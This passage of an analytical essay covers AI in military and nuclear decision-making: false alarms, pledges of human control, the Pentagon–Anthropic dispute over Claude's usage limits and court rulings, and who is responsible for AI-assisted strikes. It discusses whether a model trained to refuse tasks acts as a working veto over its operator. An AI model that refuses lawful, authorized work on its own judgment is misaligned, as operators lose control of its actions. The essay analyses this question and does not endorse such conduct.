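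An example with invented numbers shows how much the second source matters. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 100,000, and the satellites never miss an attack but raise a false alarm one night in 1,000. An alarm then means about a 1 percent chance of an attack. If radars that are equally accurate, and whose faults are independent of the satellites', also report missiles, the chance rises to about 91 percent. An officer is therefore right to doubt the satellite alarm alone, but may be making a terrible mistake by still doubting it once the radars report missiles too.

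Survivorship bias limits what we can learn from these stories. If an officer had believed a false alarm and a war had followed, few people would be left to write about it. No real attack has ever come, so everyone who doubted an alarm has turned out to be right, and an officer who disbelieved every alarm on principle would have done as well as Petrov. The cases therefore can't show that people are good at telling real attacks from false ones. They may also exaggerate how close the danger was. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on the satellites' report alone.

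Despite this objection, any one of these alarms would have started a war if a machine had launched automatically whenever the warning system reported an attack. The machine's designers could not have prevented this by planning for known faults, since nobody had expected the simulated data, the chip or the clouds.

### Promises to keep humans in control

President Biden and President Xi of China met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side defined human control or offered a way to verify it. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022. The American nuclear policy review of that year went further than the Lima statement by promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as to carrying it out.

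Congress put part of this into law in December 2024. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2025 declares that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a launch requires positive human actions to carry out the president's decision. This declaration carries no penalty and doesn't forbid any particular system. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It passed by a large majority, with the United States and Russia among the few opponents.

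These commitments were no firmer in 2026. The Lima statement remained a political promise. The Senate committee's draft ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons would be stronger than the existing declaration, but it was not yet law at the start of December.

They also address the least likely use of AI, which is software ordering a launch. No nuclear power has announced that it wants this, but armed forces do want software that sorts warnings and prepares advice. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI should help leaders decide faster but must never decide for them. A president might then see one line on a screen, "attack under way, 96 percent", and have six minutes to respond. He would have full control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Lima statement describes it, but no better way to question the line than the commander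 had to question the label on the trucks.

The greatest danger may be the loss of the second source. If one model interprets both the satellite images and the radar tracks, a fault in the model can produce both reports, and the 91 percent in the example falls towards 1 percent while the screen still shows two sensors in agreement. Software could also make a false alarm easier to spot. In 1980, a simple program might have detected that the number of missiles was fluctuating in a way it would not in a real attack. A useful rule would therefore allow AI to be used to challenge a warning, but require at least one report that reaches the president's advisers without passing through the same model. The 2022 wording could support such a rule because it covers informing the decision, while the Lima wording covers only the decision itself.

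### Anthropic's limits on military use

All of these people worked for the state that owned the weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon accused an outside supplier of trying to acquire a veto. The dispute was over the terms on which the armed forces could use Claude, the language model inside the Maven Smart System.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department, and gave them three days to accept.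 When they refused, he announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He also accused it of wanting to "seize veto power" over military operations.

The two limits were a poor veto when judged against the four conditions. Anthropic could refuse these uses in advance by contract, but the court found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would not have learned of a forbidden use in time to object. It also could not alter a deployed model or shut it down. Anthropic lost its military business because it refused.

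Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, declared that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, officers might have had to phone the company during an operation and wait for approval. That would have given Anthropic a veto on paper over the forbidden uses, though it could not have enforced it. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

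### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that the government should decide how the military uses a company's software, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can dismiss a company's executives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor of critical software that "reserves control over lawful military uses", because commanders can't be sure what the vendor will do in a war.

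In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael also made the technical argument that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. According to the California court, the government has since backed away from claiming that the company has such access. A narrower concern remains, because developers can train a model to refuse a task, and a trained refusal takes effect without anyone at the company knowing about the request. This is the closest thing to a working veto in the dispute, though the Pentagon can test for such refusals before deployment and can switch to another model.

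Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He said the company's limits came from knowledge of the model's "edge cases, and failure modes" and did not second-guess military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, the company was declining to sell its product for a use it considered unsafe, and the Pentagon remained free to pursue that use some other way.

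That freedom depends on having another way to carry out the operation. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, and during such a period a supplier's refusal could delay an operation that depends on its model. A force that wants no outside vetoes should avoid relying on a single model, whatever its contracts permit.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so two courts heard the dispute. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She held that the designation before her broke the statute, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government's views on AI. She stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose its vendors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

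On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considers authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that a company can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute was not written for the sort of danger posed by a company that is open about its limits and enforces them honestly (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

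The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the facts than on the law. Lin described a model already in use, which the company can't access. Katsas worried about how the company might design Claude, since a new version can behave differently from the old one. How serious that worry is depends on how new versions are tested. The California court found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate every new model before approving it, and it found no explanation in the government's record of why this would be insufficient.

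On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that developers will stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

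Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case. Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own and its contractors' defence work, but the rest of the government can use it.

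### What a supplier can usefully refuse

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have protected the shed. Both allowed Claude to summarize reports and help produce target lists, as long as a person approved each strike, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. A ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't stop a commander from approving a bad recommendation.

A supplier is also poorly placed to judge individual strikes. It may know how often its model mistakes a delivery truck for a missile transporter, but it knows nothing about the particular truck being targeted, and it has neither an elected mandate nor command authority. Its knowledge is better suited to ruling out a kind of use until the model has passed a test that both the supplier and the military can inspect.

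Even then, a limit in one company's contract stops applying when the buyer changes companies, as the Pentagon is now doing. A statutory limit would apply to whichever model the Pentagon bought. It would also address the Pentagon's objection to unelected executives setting limits, because Congress would have set it.

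## Who answers for the outcome

Even if Congress set limits on AI targeting, somebody would still have to answer for a strike that went wrong. In the shed case, the candidates range from whoever left the old database entry unchanged to the commander who gave the order. Calling any of them "responsible" can mean four things.

| Kind of responsibility | What it takes | In the shed case |
|---|---|---|
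| Causal | Her act or omission helped to bring about the harm | Everyone in the chain |
| Moral | She deserves blame, because she knew or should have known, and could have acted differently | Depends on what each person could have found out |
| Legal | She broke a rule that bound her, with the state of mind the rule requires | Depends on the rule and the evidence |
| Command | A subordinate committed a violation that she knew of or had reason to know of, and she failed to prevent or punish it | Nobody, if every subordinate made an honest mistake |

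Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, command responsibility concerns a commander's responsibility for crimes by her subordinates. Soldiers often use the term more loosely, to mean that a commander answers for everything her unit does. The legal doctrine adds nothing when a commander orders a strike, because she already answers for her own order. It also doesn't make her answerable for software as if it were a subordinate, because software can't commit a crime.

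States have a legal responsibility of their own. According to Human Rights Watch, a government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and has a separate duty to prosecute individuals. A state can therefore owe compensation even if nobody in its forces is guilty of a crime.

### The duty to take precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if that harm would be excessive. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances.

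This duty clearly covers the commander and the targeteer. It is less clear whether it covers the analyst, who may confirm a label without knowing that anyone plans an attack, or the administrator, who raised the cut-off with no particular attack in mind. Governments have disagreed about how far down the chain of command the duty extends. Until 2005, Switzerland maintained a reservation that the duty bound only officers at battalion level and above. Britain holds that the duty to cancel an attack falls only on people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so.

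Software can't owe a duty, so when it takes over part of the verification, the people who plan and decide remain bound, and they may rely on its output only if they have good reason to. Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), would extend the duty to the platform's settings. Because planners choose which datasets the software uses, she thinks giving it outdated data would itself violate the duty to take feasible precautions. This extension is sensible for someone preparing a particular campaign, but Bo also assumes that such platforms can flag old data, and officials could not explain why staff had expected Maven to do this.

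In *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), quoted in Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), Orenstein argues that approving a strike on a fixed, observable site without current, verified intelligence is "an independent violation" of Article 57. The people who neglected the record for years neither planned nor decided on an attack, so this argument is stronger against the state than against any of them.

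What is feasible also depends on whose abilities are counted. A commander with several hundred cards and one afternoon can't investigate every building, but her army could have assigned more analysts or struck fewer targets. The fairest reading is to judge her by what she could do and the state by what its whole force could do. Otherwise an army could excuse itself from checking by giving its officers too little time.

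The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. All three still have duties under customary law, the general practices that states accept as legally binding. The Pentagon's manual also requires these precautions, so American officers must take them even though the treaty doesn't apply.

### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable one would have done with the information available at the time. In the classic case, the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army. They didn't, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him when he gave the order.

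A commander's honest belief does not always excuse her. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". By that standard, a commander can't defend herself by saying she never opened the report attached to the card.

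It is much less clear what a reasonable commander should know about software. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical strike recommendation that arrives at 2:47 a.m. from an ally's model, with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorize the strike, and the lawyer has 30 seconds to advise. According to the essay, no published Australian doctrine sets a standard for this situation.

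If most commanders accept such recommendations in 90 seconds, doing so may start to look reasonable. American negligence law has dealt with a similar problem. In 1932 an appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios that would have received the weather warnings, even though most other tug owners didn't supply radios either. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and the same could be true of armed forces.

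### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Their arguments can be combined like this:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could control or foresee what produced it.
2. The people who build a learning machine can't foresee what it will do in every new situation.
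3. The commander who sends it into action can't foresee or control which target it will choose.
4. The machine can't deserve blame, because punishing it would make no sense.
5. So if it kills the wrong person, nobody deserves the blame.
6. It is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes. (This step is Sparrow's.)

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that humans remain in control because nothing would have happened if nobody had started the machine. That proves only that they caused the outcome. A passenger who presses the button in a lift doesn't deserve blame when the cable snaps. A better reply is that the first premise is too strict. Someone who releases a machine among civilians, knowing that it is unpredictable, can deserve blame for taking that risk even if she couldn't have predicted which person it would kill.

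The third premise fails when a person approves each strike. The commander chose the shed, and her refusal would have stopped the missile. Tiered authorization has an advantage here if any approver can stop a strike, because each of them could have prevented it. By contrast, a single Minuteman crew that refuses to turn its keys may not prevent a launch.

But the commander could still say she had no way to foresee the fish. If an informant lies to an officer, the officer can say the same and the informant is to blame, but nobody lied to the commander about the shed.

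Someone may still be to blame. Someone could have updated the entry, and a general could have ordered a check of old records before the campaign. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the worry about human-AI teams as agency being distributed in ways that obscure responsibility, but an investigator may be able to uncover it. The conclusion that nobody deserves blame follows only if everyone took reasonable care and the system failed anyway, in which case the deaths were an accident. Artillery has always caused such accidents, and few people think this alone makes it impermissible, so Sparrow's last premise seems to rule out too much.

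### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, has the opposite worry, that people will blame the wrong person. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure, which protects the system and the people behind it. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

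One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought this meant a valve had closed. It meant only that the controls had sent the valve a signal to close. A presidential commission found that the operators' actions turned the fault into a serious accident, but it also criticized their training, their procedures and the control room's design.

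An officer who approves targets could easily end up in the same position. Suppose, as in the earlier example of reviewers who share a database, that one approved target in 99 is wrong and nothing on the cards shows which. An officer who signs 300 cards will approve about three wrong targets on average, however carefully she reads. If her army punishes whoever signed, the officers who sign the most cards will be punished most, and the database will stay as it is.

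*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on human-AI military teams, warns that good people can become "cooked" when an army pairs them with unsuitable software. They may become moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over. They may also suffer moral injury or detach themselves from responsibility for their decisions. An officer could feel that the machine made a decision that an inquiry later attributes to her. The chapter suggests that armed forces monitor these effects with methods from workplace health and safety.

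### Good faith and a validated target

In 2023 an American strike in Syria aimed at an al-Qaeda leader killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto. US Central Command later announced that its forces had misidentified the target but complied with the law of armed conflict and with Pentagon policy. The investigation found "several issues that could be improved", though many of its findings are classified. The published findings don't mention AI.

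If that account is correct, a mistaken killing can be lawful even when no learning machine is involved. But a lawful strike can still involve avoidable failures. According to KOAA's *US mistakenly killed civilian in airstrike targeting al Qaeda leader in Syria*, senators had written that an internal Pentagon investigation found evidence of "confirmation bias" in the selection of targets. If everyone in an office shares a bias, comparing one member with her colleagues may not reveal the fault, because they might all have acted the same way.

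Suppose the commander in the shed case relied in good faith on a target that her staff had vetted and validated. If the card showed that the entry was six years old, she had a reason to doubt it. She also had time to check it, because the convoy was 24 hours away and a drone needed only eight hours. In that case, her good faith would not excuse her, and blaming her would not make her a crumple zone.

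If the card didn't show the date and she had no reason to ask, she probably acted as a reasonable commander would have. Convicting her would then be unjust, and an inquiry should examine whoever decided that cards need not show dates and the generals who accepted this. The tracing condition requires someone who both understood the system's limits and accepted responsibility for its use, and the inquiry may find that nobody did both. That would have been a good reason to reject the arrangement before the strike, but it wouldn't make the commander guilty.

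### Recklessness and the Minab finding

In *The Iranian School Strike*, Rona (2026) asks whether the strike at Minab was excusable, a violation of the law or a war crime. Bo notes that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, though a gross failure can be evidence of the state of mind that a war crime requires. An officer who knew of a risk and went ahead was reckless, while one who only should have known of it was negligent.

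The UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had been reckless because it struck the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" purposefully attacked a girls' school. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the charge, because an attack can be reckless without being purposeful.

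Awareness is the hardest part of the finding to prove. Bo thinks the building was so visibly a school that the people who targeted it could hardly deny having accepted the risk. But only someone who looked at a picture would have seen that it was a school, and staff may have looked at the label instead. The alerts that senior commanders reportedly waived are better evidence, since an officer who waives an alert knows that the record may be wrong. Whether the officer knew of a *substantial* risk would depend partly on how often flagged records turn out to be wrong.

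The mission also attributed this awareness to the United States, whereas a criminal court would have to convict a particular person. The officer who waived the alert may not have ordered the strike. The mission required only "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it received no American replies to its questions. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticizes the mission's reasoning, even though its author considers the whole attack on Iran an act of aggression. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

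Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) questions the common view that it is enough under customary law. The standard could determine whether the American attack that killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 was a war crime. According to Opinio Juris' *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* (2020), it clearly was not if the law requires purpose or knowledge, but that is far less certain if recklessness is enough.

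An earlier essay, Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), objects that treating recklessness as intent would criminalize commanders who cause lawful collateral damage, since they know that bystanders will die. A court could avoid this by applying recklessness only to doubts about what the target is. A commander who bombs a building she thinks may be a school could then be reckless, but one who bombs a known missile store, expecting two neighbours to die, would not be, because she has no doubt about what she is aiming at.

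### Records that would let an investigator reconstruct a recommendation

A death toll alone can't establish who answers for an attack. Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, writes that the law almost always defines crimes of attack in terms of conduct. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, notes that the destruction of civilian housing doesn't always mean the attack was indiscriminate. This helps explain why, as Trumbull (2026) observes in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, the law is poorly suited to giving the public quick answers after civilians die.

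An investigator can interview the staff, but she also needs records made at the time to reconstruct a recommendation. The supplier may have changed the model since, and even an unchanged language model can answer the same question differently.

| What the investigator needs to establish | Record |
|---|---|
| The data behind the recommendation | Every input with its source and date, and the database entry as it stood that day |
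| How the software processed the data | The model version, the settings and cut-offs, and who approved them |
| What the software produced | The original labels, confidence figures, summaries and rankings, including discarded options |
| What each person saw | A timed copy of the screen, with any alerts |
| What each person did | The sources she opened, her changes and objections, and her reason for approving or waiving |
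| Whether the recommendation was right | What a later inquiry found at the site |

The copy of the screen is especially important for proving recklessness, because an alert in a database doesn't prove that the officer saw it. A log of only the approver's clicks would help to create a moral crumple zone, in which she takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, because it would show how briefly she looked at the card but not why the card was wrong.

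Some of this needs no new software. The Cove essay proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence, the model's name and the origin of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each item before authorizing the strike. The unit would then keep a record for review. The essay's checklist for the lawyer ends with the question of what the commander and lawyer would want to know if they had ten more seconds. A written answer would show an investigator which doubts the two had no time to pursue.

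Bo mentions blockchain audit trails, which make later changes to a record detectable. They can't supply information that nobody recorded. An inspector outside the chain of command could also protect the records by keeping a copy.

### "No way of knowing"

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that the military had used computer vision to identify possible threats. One strike, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later acknowledged killing him and sent his family a letter of condolence.

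Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that its journalists and *The Independent* asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

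Both statements can be true if nobody checked whether AI was used. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments, says the assessments have not examined the technology used to select the target. The second statement is narrower than an admission that the military can never tell whether it used AI. But Moore was talking about a single night of strikes, and two years later the military still couldn't say whether her description applied to this strike.

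If the software picked out the car, the same fault could recur in the next desert strike. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert terrain such as western Iraq. If the software didn't pick out the car, investigators should look for the error elsewhere. The agency that runs Project Maven already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. Copying that notice into the record of each strike would help investigators know where to start.

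Al-Rawi's brother says the family received no compensation from the American military. If they claimed reparation for a violation, they would need evidence of what the people who chose the target knew and could have checked. The military says it can't tell whether software helped choose the target.
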